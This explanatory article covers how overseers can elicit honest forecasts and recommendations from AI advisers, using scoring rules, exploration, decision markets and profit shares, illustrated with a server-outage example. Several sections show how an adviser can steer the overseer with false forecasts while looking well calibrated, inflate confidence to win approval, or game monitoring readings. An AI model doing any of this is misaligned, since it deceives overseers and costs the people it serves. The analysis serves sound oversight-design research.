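# The cost of exploration when asking AI systems for honest advice about actions not taken

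## What the overseer asks and what can be observed

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a particular action, such as the chance that a patient recovers if the surgeon operates, or that a firm makes a profit if it builds a wind farm. Decision makers have long sought such forecasts from experts, and they now ask AI systems for them too. But they can make each decision only once, so they see the result of the action they take and never learn what the other actions would have led to. That means they can't tell how good the advice about those other actions was. One remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action in order to see its result. However, some of the actions tried this way will be worse than the one the decision maker would otherwise have picked.

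The overseer is the person or body that asks for advice, chooses the action and scores the advice. The adviser is the AI system that gives the advice.

Some AI safety proposals rely on forecasts of this kind. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system, Scientist AI, whose core only predicts and pursues no goals of its own. A guardrail built on that core estimates the probability that a candidate action will cause a specific harm, and the system does not take the action if the estimate is too high compared with doing nothing. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The predictor forecasts the patch's consequences, and a deployment layer lets the patch through only if they meet preset safety thresholds. If the layer blocks the patch, nobody finds out whether the forecast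 of harm was right.

### An outage and three ways to respond

Suppose a company's servers have gone down. The overseer can restart them, roll the software back to its previous version, or switch customers to a backup site. Service then either returns within the hour or does not. If it does not, the company loses $10,000, and there are no other costs. The adviser gives a probability for each outcome under each action.

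| Action | Restored within the hour | Not restored | Expected cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.80 | 0.20 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Rollback | 0.70 | 0.30 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Switch to backup site | 0.10 | 0.90 | $9,000 | $7,000 |

The adviser supplies the two columns of probabilities. Each row adds up to one because exactly one of the two outcomes will occur under any given action. The overseer computes the expected cost, which is the chance of failure times $10,000, and the gap, which is how much worse an action is, in expected value, than the best one available. Unless the text says otherwise, the probabilities in the table are both what the adviser believes and what is true.

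Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use a table of the same form for a company choosing between solar and wind energy, with one row per action and one column per outcome. They point out that a weather forecaster predicts the one future everybody will see, whereas an adviser to a decision maker predicts several possible futures, and the decision determines which of them anybody sees. If the overseer restarts the servers and service comes back, that result is evidence about the first row only. After a hundred more outages, all met with a restart, the overseer would have learned a good deal about restarts but nothing about the backup site.

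Each row has to describe what the action would cause, which past records don't always show. If engineers have mostly used restarts on minor faults, the share of past restarts that worked will overstate how well a restart fixes a serious one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, require in their analysis that a forecast used to guide a choice predict the action's causal effect. They also distinguish two kinds of correctness. A table is "observationally correct" if it is right about the actions that have some chance of being taken, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right about those that have none.

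### Scoring one forecast

If the overseer is certain to restart, there is no choice of action to consider. The adviser reports a probability of success, the overseer sees what happens, and a formula called a scoring rule turns the report and the outcome into a reward.

The obvious rule is to pay the adviser the probability it gave to whatever occurred. That rule rewards exaggeration. An adviser that believes in a 0.80 chance of success and says so expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By claiming certainty it expects 0.80. The meteorologist Glenn Brier had this kind of problem in mind in the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could find it easier to study the verification formula than the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score built on squared errors, which leaves them nothing to gain by it. In the form that Chen and colleagues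 use, and that the rest of this text adopts, the quadratic rule is

score = 2p(outcome) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast),

where p(outcome) is the probability the adviser gave to what actually happened. The second term is the brake on exaggeration, since the sum of squares grows as a forecast becomes more extreme. Here is what an adviser that believes in a 0.80 chance of success can expect from four different reports.

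| Reported chance of success | Score if restored | Score if not | Expected score | Loss from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The honest report wins, and doubling the size of the lie from 0.10 to 0.20 quadruples the loss. A line of algebra shows why this holds for every belief. Write q for the adviser's true probabilities and p for the reported ones. The expected score is 2Σqp − Σp², which rearranges to

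Σq² − Σ(p − q)².

The adviser's report does not affect the first term. The second term is a penalty that is zero only when the report matches the adviser's belief for every outcome. In a yes/no forecast, overstating the chance of success by d also understates the chance of failure by d, so the penalty is d² + d² = 2d².

A scheme with this property is strictly proper, meaning that reporting one's true beliefs gives a higher expected score than any other report. Chen and colleagues give the example of paying an expert $5 whatever happens. This scheme is proper because no report pays more than an honest one, but it is not strictly proper because dishonest reports pay the same.

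The same rule appears in different forms in the statistical literature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, subtract a constant of 1, which doesn't change incentives. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, and Boeken and colleagues score a yes/no forecast on a single probability, so their penalty is d² rather than 2d². The sign convention also varies. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, most recent work treats the score as a penalty to minimise.

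Multiplying the score by a positive number leaves the rule strictly proper, so the overseer can raise the penalty for lying by paying more per point. Misstating a probability by 0.05 lowers the expected score by only 0.005 points, which is worth 50 cents at $100 a point and $50 at $10,000 a point. The proof of honesty assumes that the adviser cares only about maximising its expected score, so the payment must outweigh anything else the adviser could gain by lying. If it would gain the equivalent of $10 from a misstatement of 0.05, the overseer has to pay more than $2,000 a point.

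### Why ask for the whole table

Asking only which action to take would be easier for an overseer. For a single outage where only the $10,000 is at stake, the answer "restart" would be enough.

The first reason to want more than a recommendation is that the adviser rarely knows everything the overseer cares about. Suppose a restart would also wipe out unsaved customer orders worth $1,500, and nobody told the adviser. With the table, the overseer can add $1,500 to the first row, compare the new total of $3,500 with $3,000 for the rollback, and roll back. The overseer could not make that correction from the recommendation alone. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the general problem for AI systems. To reward an adviser for good recommendations, the overseer must specify how good every outcome is, which is often difficult. The quadratic rule does not require this. It does not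 use the $10,000 figure, and the overseer can decide the value of the outcomes later or change its mind about them.

Hudson adds that the probabilities can be worth having for themselves. "Restart" is the right answer whether the restart works four times in five or ninety-nine times in a hundred, but only in the first case should the overseer be waking a second engineer. (The table has limits as a contingency plan. Its 0.70 is for a rollback as the first response, and a rollback after a failed restart needs a forecast of its own.)

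The overseer can also check probabilities against outcomes. Over many outages in which the adviser put the chance of a successful restart at 0.80, about 80% of the restarts should work. Any difference shows how far off the adviser is and in which direction, and the comparison can also be used to train the next version of the system.

Some experimental evidence supports giving people material to weigh instead of a verdict. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argued that decision aids should offer evidence for and against each option and let the person choose which options to examine. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compares that approach with ordinary recommendations in a controlled experiment. People given evidence decided more accurately and were less likely to follow the machine when it was wrong, though slightly more likely to ignore it when it was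 right. The participants worked with evidence about hypotheses, not with a probability for each action, so the result supports using the table only indirectly.

### Honesty, accuracy and the choice of action

Three questions about this kind of advice are easy to confuse: whether the AI benefits from being honest, whether its forecast is accurate, and whether the overseer took the best action. Any combination of answers is possible.

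An adviser might sincerely put the backup site's chance at 0.10 because it has not learned of last month's upgrade, after which the true figure is 0.95. Its report is honest but badly wrong. A strictly proper scheme still rewards it for saying what it believes, and the overseer who relies on it restarts the servers when switching would have been better. Another adviser might believe the 0.10 but report 0.40. The overseer still restarts, which is the best action, and never discovers the lie. Even when the adviser is both honest and right, the company loses $1,000 in expectation if the overseer tries a rollback as a test.

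Researchers draw these distinctions in different terms. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is calibrated and does not shape its answers to bring about some effect, and they state that an honest predictor can be mistaken. They try to achieve honesty by keeping the consequences of a prediction out of the training signal, whereas a scoring scheme relies on reward. Boeken and colleagues distinguish whether a scoring rule elicits correct forecasts from whether it serves the decision maker's interests, which earlier work had treated as the same question.

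A high score also doesn't prove that the adviser's forecasts are accurate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different situations reflect both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the situations were. In the outage example, an adviser with perfectly honest and accurate forecasts averages 0.68 points if the overseer chooses a restart, 0.58 for a rollback and 0.82 for a switch to the backup site. The switch scores highest because it almost always fails, which makes its outcome easy to predict. An adviser scored only on the action taken can therefore raise its score by using false forecasts to steer the overseer towards the switch.

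### Two reasons to explore, and two costs

To make honesty the better strategy in every row, the overseer has to leave every action some chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues prove that this is necessary in any scheme of the kind they study. An action's exploration probability is the chance that the overseer takes that action in order to test it. The expected loss is this probability times the gap. A 1% chance of a rollback costs $10 per outage and a 1% chance of a switch costs $70, for a total of $80.

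The incentive cost is the expected loss from the exploration needed to make honest reports the adviser's best choice. It can be very small. Chen and colleagues show that the overseer can take its preferred action with probability as close to one as it likes, provided the reward when it takes another action is large enough to make up for how rarely that happens. If the overseer cuts the chance of a switch from 1% to 0.01% and raises the reward to match, the expected loss falls from $70 per outage to 70 cents, and the adviser has the same reason as before to tell the truth about the backup site.

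The verification cost is the expected loss from the exploration needed for the overseer to learn whether the forecasts are accurate. Higher rewards don't reduce it, because the overseer lacks observations. If the overseer wants to see 30 switches to the backup site before it trusts the 0.10, and each switch costs $7,000 in expectation, the 30 cost $210,000, no matter how many outages they are spread over. With a one-in-ten-thousand chance of switching at each outage, collecting them would also take 300,000 outages on average. Hudson makes the same point about machine learning, where arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

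The two costs overlap, since a single test can both keep the adviser honest and inform the overseer. The $210,000 figure also depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. If the backup site actually works 95% of the time, a switch costs $500 on average and a restart costs $2,000, so each test saves the overseer an average of $1,500.

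## How advice goes wrong when untaken actions are never scored

The simplest way to use a table of forecasts is to take the action with the best forecast, score that forecast against the outcome, and ignore the other rows. The overseer doesn't have to test any other actions, and the scoring rule is strictly proper for the forecast it scores. But the adviser's forecasts also determine which action is taken, and so which forecast is scored.

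### Talking down the good actions

In the outage example, an honest adviser expects 0.68 points from the restart and would expect 0.82 from a switch to the backup site. To get the higher score, it has to make the backup site look like the best of the three options. It can do this by telling the truth about the backup site and lying about the other two.

| Action | True chance | False report | Expected score if the overseer takes it |
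|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.445 |
| Rollback | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.265 |
| Switch to backup site | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The overseer reads the false table, sees three poor options and switches to the least bad. The adviser gains 0.14 points, worth $14 at $100 a point, and the company loses $7,000 in expectation. Lying in the first two rows carries heavy penalties, but the adviser never incurs them because the overseer never restarts or rolls back.

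Exaggerating the backup site's chances would not have worked. To beat an honest 0.80 for the restart, the adviser would have to claim at least 0.81 for the switch, and its expected score would fall to about −0.19. The overseer scores only the forecast for the action taken, so the adviser is penalized for overstating that action's chances but not for understating the chances of the alternatives.

The overseer would not see the problem in the records either. Over a hundred such outages, about ten switches would work, as the adviser forecast, so an auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would find the adviser very well calibrated. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the table is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. The company would have lost an expected $700,000 compared with restarting every time.

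An adviser may also want a particular decision for reasons outside the score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes an AI agent that has to report how confident it is before an overseer lets it act alone. The overseer scores every report against the outcome, but a confident report also wins approval and the reward that comes with doing the task. The overseer can outweigh this, or any other outside gain, by paying more per point. In the outage example, higher pay would make things worse because the adviser lies to raise the score itself, so doubling the pay per point doubles the gain from lying.

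### Why a different scoring formula is not enough

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. This is an example of a decision rule, the overseer's announced way of turning forecasts into a probability for each action, and it gives the best-looking action probability one and the others zero. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the adviser the right incentives under this decision rule.

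A rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that forecasting 0.9 before a success earns the same score as forecasting 0.1 before a failure. Under any symmetric, strictly proper rule, an honest adviser's expected score depends only on how far the true chance of success is from one half, and it rises with that distance. The adviser therefore prefers the action whose outcome is most predictable, whether that outcome is success or failure. When the best action has a 0.80 chance of success, the adviser would expect a higher score from steering the overseer to any action with a chance below 0.20. If the backup site's chance were 0.25, an honest forecast for it would earn only 0.625, so the adviser would have no reason to steer the overseer there, and the scheme would produce the right choice by luck.

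Another common rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. Scores are zero or below, and higher is better. An honest adviser again expects the highest score for the switch, at −0.33, compared with −0.50 for the restart and −0.61 for the rollback.

An asymmetric rule that rewards successes more than failures can remove the adviser's incentive to steer the decision, but it doesn't make the whole table trustworthy. If the adviser reports 0.60 for the rollback when it believes 0.70, the overseer still restarts, and the adviser's expected score is the same. The rule is therefore not strictly proper, because an honest report scores no better than this false one. The same is true of any rule that scores only the action taken, as long as the overseer is certain to take the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by having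 the decision maker choose partly at random.

### Cancelled bets

A decision market collects forecasts from many people by letting them bet. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to an article he published in 1999. The decision maker opens one market for each action, compares the prices, and takes the action that looks best. Bets on that action pay out according to the result, and the market cancels and refunds all other bets. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy. Voters choose the goals, and betting markets pick the policies most likely to meet them.

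Chen and colleagues show how a trader can exploit the refunds. In their version, traders take turns revising a public forecast. Each earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so the market pays only for improvements. A company will invest in solar or wind, whichever has the better forecast, and the last trader to act disagrees with the market's forecast for solar.

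| Investment | Market's forecast of a profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the trader honestly corrects the solar forecast to 1/3, wind looks better at 2/5 and the company builds wind. The market then cancels the solar bets, including the trader's valuable correction. The wind bets stand, but the trader earns nothing from them because the wind forecast was already right.

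Now suppose the trader corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, so the company builds solar. The trader has moved the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3, the chance the trader believes is right. Under the quadratic rule an error of d costs 2d², so removing an error of 1/3 earns 2/9. The false claim about wind costs the trader nothing because the market cancels the bets on wind. By the trader's own estimate, the company's chance of a profit has dropped from 40% with wind to 33% with solar.

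The example doesn't depend on the quadratic rule. An honest trader earns exactly zero under any scoring rule, because they leave the wind forecast unchanged. Lying has a positive expected reward under every strictly proper rule, because replacing a forecast the trader thinks is wrong with their true belief always does. A trader steers the decision towards the action the market has most wrong, whereas a single adviser steers it towards the action that is easiest to predict. Making the scoring rule asymmetric therefore doesn't remove the trader's incentive to lie.

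The trick works only for whoever trades last. If someone with the same beliefs could trade afterward, they would move wind back up to 2/5 and the company would build wind, earning the second trader 0.32 and losing the first trader 0.32. An overseer with one adviser has nobody to make that correcting trade, which is one reason for interest in competing predictors.

Othman and Sandholm were the first to show that traders can manipulate decision markets in this way. They found that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by causing a worse one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites this finding as a sign of how hard it is to make real decisions with anything resembling a prediction market.

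### Honest prices that mislead

Forecasts can also mislead when nobody is trying to change the decision. Suppose the backup site works on one night in ten and fails on the others. After the adviser reports, an engineer tests the site, and the overseer switches only if the test succeeds. The overseer then scores the switch forecast only on good nights, when service always returns, so a forecast of 1.00 scores highest. That forecast is correct for the nights when the overseer switches after a successful test. But if the overseer skips the test one night and relies on the table, the switch has a one-in-ten chance of working.

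The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that decision markets have this defect in general. Traders price an action by how things tend to go when the decision maker takes it, which can differ from what the action causes. In one of Dynomight's examples, a trader believes that replacing Elon Musk as Tesla's chief executive would slightly help the company. The trader still bets on a low share price if the board fires Musk, because a firing would suggest that the board's chair had turned against him and might go on to harm the company.

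Dynomight uses a market on two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the decision maker promises to follow only the prices. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When the market closes, the organiser tosses whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

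Bolton Bailey ran this market in 2025 on the betting site Manifold, adding a rule that the organiser would reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, traders quickly pushed coin B's price to 90%. Another user opened side markets to try to correct the price, but it stayed far above coin A's.

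The traders were behaving sensibly. Consider someone who buys coin B at a price of x dollars before the reveal. If the coin always lands heads, its price will rise above coin A's, the organiser will toss it, and the buyer will make 1 − x. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse, the organiser will toss coin A, and the buyer will get a refund. The expected profit is

0.59 × (1 − x) + 0.41 × 0,

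which is positive at any price below $1. The break-even price is a full dollar for a coin with a 59% chance of heads.

Hanson's analysis of the same market helps to explain why the price might stop at 90 cents. It allows for a small chance, α, that the market picks the wrong coin after the reveal. A buyer then sometimes misses a win and sometimes gets stuck with a coin that always lands tails, and breaks even when

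0.59 × (1 − α) × (1 − x) = 0.41 × α × x.

The break-even price is 96 cents when α is 5% and 90 cents when α is about 14%. When α is 50%, the choice has nothing to do with what the coin is like, and the price is 59 cents, the true chance of heads. Traders may also have wanted some return for tying up their money, so the observed price isn't enough to work out what error rate they had in mind.

Anyone who read the prices early would have concluded that coin B was a much better bet. The market's choice was still good because it came after the reveal. Waiting and then tossing the better coin gives heads about 84% of the time, compared with 60% for choosing coin A at the start. Dynomight accepts that the prices were right when the market closed.

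A second version of the game, also from Dynomight, leads to bad choices as well as odd prices. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals coin B's nature, and any other number changes nothing. Closing and revealing are equally likely to come first. If the close comes first, the organiser tosses coin B as long as its price is higher than coin A's, and a buyer who paid x expects to make 0.59 − x. If the reveal comes first, the buyer either wins 1 − x or gets a refund, as before. The break-even price is about 74 cents, well above coin A's 60, so when the close comes first the organiser tosses the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same arithmetic gives a price of 62 cents for a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads, and choosing that coin over coin A lowers the chance by fifteen points.

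A reader commenting on Dynomight's post objected that buyers overpay for an option only while it is unlikely to win, and sell once it looks as if the market might choose it before the facts are known. This holds for some coins. If coin B had only a 30% chance of heads, traders would bid it up to just under 60 cents, because above that level an early close would leave them holding a bad bet. The price would be far too high, but the organiser would still toss the right coin. The objection fails for the 45% coin, because the prospect of a reveal outweighs the risk of an early close.

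### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that the prices are badly biased in both versions of the game, but he replies that both contain the same avoidable sequence, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He calls the result decision selection bias and says he discussed it as early as 1999. If no new information can arrive between the pricing and the decision, traders have no reason to treat the decision as a clue to something else.

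Most of Hanson's remedies are meant to close that interval. He proposes that people who know what the decision maker knows should be free to trade, and that the decision maker should announce the time of the decision shortly before making it. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog, adds that the market should make the decision directly where possible, with prices measured over a short, known period. For the game with the daily draw, Hanson would open a new market before each possible closing time, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the options. A trader who expected useful news would then bet on waiting, and the price of coin B would no longer include the chance of a reveal.

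Scott Alexander proposed a related fix in *Mantic Monday* (2026). In his example, growth would always be three percentage points higher under the Democrats than under the Republicans. There is a 25% chance of an oil discovery before the election, which would raise growth under either party and help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets would attribute some of the growth from oil to the Republicans, shrinking the Democrats' apparent advantage from 3 points to about 1.4. Alexander would add a second set of markets, in which people bet today on what the first set's prices will be on the eve of the election. By then everyone will know whether oil has been found, so the expected difference in prices is the full 3 points. Alexander acknowledges that the fix fails if something traders still can't see on the eve of the election affects both the vote and the economy.

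Dynomight also offers a proof that changing the payouts can't solve the problem. Suppose the market refunds all bets on an option if its final price falls below some cut-off. Two traders agree about how the option would turn out if the price ends above the cut-off, but disagree about how it would turn out otherwise. Every possible payout has the same expected value for both of them, so they bid the same amount even though their overall beliefs about the option differ. The proof requires the traders to think that the price might end on either side of the cut-off. Hanson's designs try to remove that uncertainty before the final price forms, so they don't contradict the proof. But once an option is certain to lose, its traders are certain of a refund, and its price no longer has to reflect what anyone believes about it.

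How often the bias matters in practice remains in dispute. *Decision Selection Bias* gives a deliberately bad case, in which a company's board has better information than the traders and the prices favour keeping a chief executive whom it should dismiss. The post reports that the problem is rare across a range of other assumptions, and says that there is a limit to what theory can show without laboratory experiments. The Manifold article likewise calls the coin market artificial, since real traders never know the odds exactly and seldom have a scheduled reveal. Bailey's market shows that traders will respond to the incentive when it is obvious, but not how large the distortion would be in a market on a merger or a tax.

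The Manifold article also reports a lighter test, in which traders used a decision market to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors and won 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

Except for occasionally choosing at random, Hanson's remedies don't deal with steering. In the solar and wind example, no information arrives between the price and the decision, yet the last trader still profits by lying about wind. Announcing the exact moment of decision could even help that trader by showing when to trade, although measuring prices over a period gives rivals some time to respond. Occasional random choice can remove both faults if bets count only when the choice was random.

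## When a recommendation alone is enough

An overseer who doesn't need the table of forecasts can avoid exploration altogether. The overseer asks the adviser to name one action, always takes it, and pays the adviser a fixed share of the resulting value. Chen and colleagues suggest that the company choosing between solar and wind energy could offer one expert a percentage of its profit and build whatever the expert recommends.

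In the outage example, restoring service within the hour saves the company $10,000. Suppose the adviser receives 1% of that, or $100 if service returns in time and nothing otherwise. By its own forecasts it expects $80 from a restart, $70 from a rollback and $10 from a switch to the backup site, so it recommends the restart. Steering the overseer to the switch, which was profitable for the adviser under the quadratic rule, would now cost it $70. The incentive cost is zero because the overseer never takes an action as a test.

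### Which preferences a payment can match

Chen and colleagues call a payment formula a recommendation rule if it always makes the overseer's preferred action the most profitable one to recommend. They treat each row of the table as a lottery over outcomes and prove that a recommendation rule exists exactly when some convex function u gives the higher number to whichever lottery the overseer prefers. Convex means that a blend of two lotteries never gets a higher number than the matching average of their two numbers. (There is also a technical condition on the slope of u where an outcome has probability zero.)

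An overseer who maximises expected value meets the condition, because the expected value of a blend is exactly the average. So does a cautious overseer who treats a $20,000 loss as more than twice as bad as a $10,000 loss, as long as the payment uses those adjusted values instead of dollars.

A tournament organiser who wants the most even match possible does not meet this condition. The organiser sees only who won, so the adviser's payment can depend only on whether the home or away side wins. An even match earns the adviser, on average, halfway between the two payments, so a match that one of the sides is certain to win would pay at least as much.

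If a suitable u exists, the overseer asks for a forecast p along with the recommendation and draws the tangent to u at p. For each outcome, the overseer pays the height of the tangent at the point where that outcome is certain. An honest adviser then expects a payment of exactly u(p) from recommending an action, so it ranks the actions as the overseer does. If the overseer maximises expected value, u can be a straight line, and the payment is simply a share of the value.

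### Why paying for detail spoils the recommendation

Most overseers would also like to know how the recommended action is likely to turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study decision scoring rules, which reward the adviser according to its forecast for the recommended action and the actual outcome. They prove that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and about that action's expected value, but not about any other feature of its outcomes.

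With two outcomes, the overseer loses no information, because an expected value of $8,000 can only mean a 0.80 chance of saving $10,000. That changes if a partial restoration worth $5,000 is also possible. For example, one action might be certain to produce it, while another restores service fully 80% of the time and otherwise fails. The overseer pays the 1% share plus $100 a point for the forecast under the quadratic rule.

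| Recommended action | Value to the company | 1% share | Expected pay for the forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain partial restoration | $5,000 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| 80% chance of full restoration | $8,000 | $80 | $68 | $148 |

The adviser recommends the partial restoration, and the company loses $3,000 in expectation. Paying the adviser less for the forecast reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. At $1 a point, the adviser still prefers a certain partial restoration, with expected pay of $51.00, to a 50.4% chance of a full one, with expected pay of $50.90, even though the chance of a full restoration is worth $40 more to the company.

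Other scoring formulas have the same defect. Two actions can have equal expected value but different spreads of outcomes. If honest forecasts got a higher expected score for the first action, the adviser would keep recommending it even after a slight improvement made the second better. A proper rule must therefore give honest forecasts the same expected score for both actions.

Lying about the spread of outcomes therefore can't lower the adviser's expected reward. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries of equal expected value, an adviser that sees the result can forecast the chosen lottery, while one that doesn't can forecast only the blend of the two. If accuracy about the spread raised the expected reward, the first adviser could earn more on average. But the blend has the same expected value as each lottery, so honest forecasts of all three must earn the same expected reward.

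This rules out paying for an honest statement of the variance, or of the chance of a particular failure. If a corrupted database and a dead disk cost the company the same amount, the adviser's pay can't depend on which one happened. An overseer who cares about the difference has to include it in the value.

Adding a second adviser can avoid this problem. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first adviser recommends an action in return for a share of the value, and the overseer always follows the recommendation. The second adviser is paid under the quadratic rule to forecast the result, and has no reason to distort the forecast because it can't change the action. But if the overseer uses those forecasts to overturn recommendations, the second adviser can again profit from distorting them to influence which action is taken.

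### Shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the overseer's project. The overseer sets a price schedule that doesn't depend on the recommendation, and the adviser reveals the project's expected value by how many shares it buys.

For the outage, suppose one share pays $100 if service returns in time, and the adviser can buy any fraction of it. The price starts at zero and rises steadily with the amount bought, reaching a rate of $100 a share at one full share. An adviser that recommends a restart values a share at $80, so it stops buying at 0.80 of a share, when the price reaches $80 a share. Because the earlier fractions were cheaper, it pays $32 in total for a holding it values at $64.

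| Recommendation | Expected worth of one share | Fraction bought | Price paid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | $80 | 0.80 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| Rollback | $70 | 0.70 | $24.50 | $24.50 |
| Switch to backup site | $10 | 0.10 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The restart is still the most profitable recommendation, and the adviser now also earns less if it misstates the restart's chances. If it bought 0.90 of a share to make the restart look better, it would pay $40.50 for a holding worth $72 and make 50 cents less than if it had reported the chances accurately.

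One weakness is that the adviser gains little from a better choice when every option is poor. Choosing an action with a 0.10 chance over one with a 0.05 chance earns it an extra 37.5 cents, compared with $5 under the flat 1% share. The overseer can correct this by giving the adviser one share free and selling it additional shares.

### How large a share

If the adviser already has the information and no other interest in the decision, any positive share of the profit is enough to make recommending the best action worthwhile. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, give a trillionth of the profit as an example of what earlier theory allows. Their paper studies an adviser that has to pay for its information. Suppose a diagnostic scan would raise expected profit by $1,000 by improving the choice of action. An adviser with a 1% share would expect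 to gain $10 from the scan, so it would skip the scan if the computing time cost it $11.

When the overseer knows nothing about what information costs, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee gives a single adviser half the value obtained. The overseer then falls short of the ideal by at most half of what the best information was worth. With n advisers, each gets 1/(n + 1) of the value, and the guarantee weakens as n grows. The problem is much easier if the overseer can see the costs, because it can reimburse them and add a small share of the value. An overseer that runs the AI system can often see the computing bill.

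The adviser's share should also be the same percentage for every outcome. An adviser that earned a bonus only for full restorations would recommend a 40% chance of one, worth $4,000 on average, over a certain partial restoration worth $5,000. Even with a fixed percentage, we have to assume that the adviser cares only about its average pay, which Chen and colleagues think is reasonable when the rewards are small.

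An adviser with its own stake in the decision needs a larger share. If it would gain $15 from a rollback, a 1% share still leaves it $5 better off recommending one, so the overseer has to offer more than 1.5%.

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an AI agent that exaggerates an action's chance of success to get it approved. They show that an overseer who knows how much the agent values approval can correct for the exaggeration.

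Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.50 chance of success, pays $100 a point under the quadratic rule, and knows that approval is worth $8 to the agent. Overstating a chance by 0.20 also costs the agent $8 (2 × 0.2² × $100). If the overseer sets the bar at 0.70, the agent gains by clearing it only if the true chance is above 0.50. The overseer therefore approves the right actions, even though some of the reports are false. In this model the agent loses money for inaccuracy even when the overseer refuses approval, so the model applies only where the overseer can find out how a blocked action would have turned out.

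### Several advisers

The same limits apply to each adviser in a group, as long as any of them might hold information that changes the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive from this the rule that no adviser in a market for advice may profit if the project fails. The rule forbids short-selling, which means selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back for less. Suppose everyone expects a restart, so a share that pays $100 on success trades at $80. An adviser could sell one short, persuade the overseer to switch to the backup site, and expect to buy the share back for $10.

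Banning short-selling removes the way traders in an ordinary prediction market earn money by correcting a price that is too high. The overseer also cannot pay advisers according to how much they change its mind, because advisers must earn the same for two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value, even if one overturns the decision and the other changes nothing. The overseer can, however, set each adviser's pay beforehand, according to how useful it expects that adviser's information to be.

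### What the overseer gives up

To reward the adviser with a share of the result's value, the overseer has to put a figure on that value. The quadratic rule does not require one. If the figure omits the unsaved orders that a restart would erase, the adviser will recommend the restart even though a rollback would cost the company less, and it will have no incentive to mention the orders.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) proves that no scoring rule can ensure that a single adviser always reports the simplest set of outcomes that is enough for the right decision. In some cases the overseer would choose correctly with all the outcomes lumped together, so that report has to earn the top score. But then the adviser can also lump them together when doing so hides something important.

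The adviser also gains from anything that raises the measured value, even if the real value doesn't rise. If the company pays based on its monitoring system's readings, an action that makes the system wrongly show service as restored earns the adviser the full $100.

The adviser isn't rewarded for honesty about the alternatives, so if the overseer asked for the other rows of the table, the adviser could make them up without losing any reward. This can be partly fixed when the overseer knows something the adviser does not. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the adviser give a separate recommendation for each thing the overseer might know, such as "restart if there are no unsaved orders, roll back if there are", and the overseer follows whichever branch applies. The adviser has reason to get both branches right if it thinks either might apply and if its reward takes account of lost orders.

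Nor does the overseer find out whether the adviser's beliefs about the alternatives are correct, which still takes exploration.

These last two losses largely disappear when the action doesn't affect the outcome. An overseer renting servers for tomorrow's traffic will see the traffic whatever it rents, so it can work out what each option would have been worth. For such cases, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores a recommendation against the outcome, even if the overseer ignored it. The method fails if the advice determines what the overseer observes, as it does in the outage.

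### A test

A recommendation is enough if all of the following hold:

- The overseer can put a figure on the result that covers everything it cares about.
- The adviser can't raise that figure without improving the result.
- The adviser would lose more from its share by recommending a worse action than it could gain elsewhere.
- The overseer is willing to follow the recommendation without knowing how the alternatives compare or testing them.

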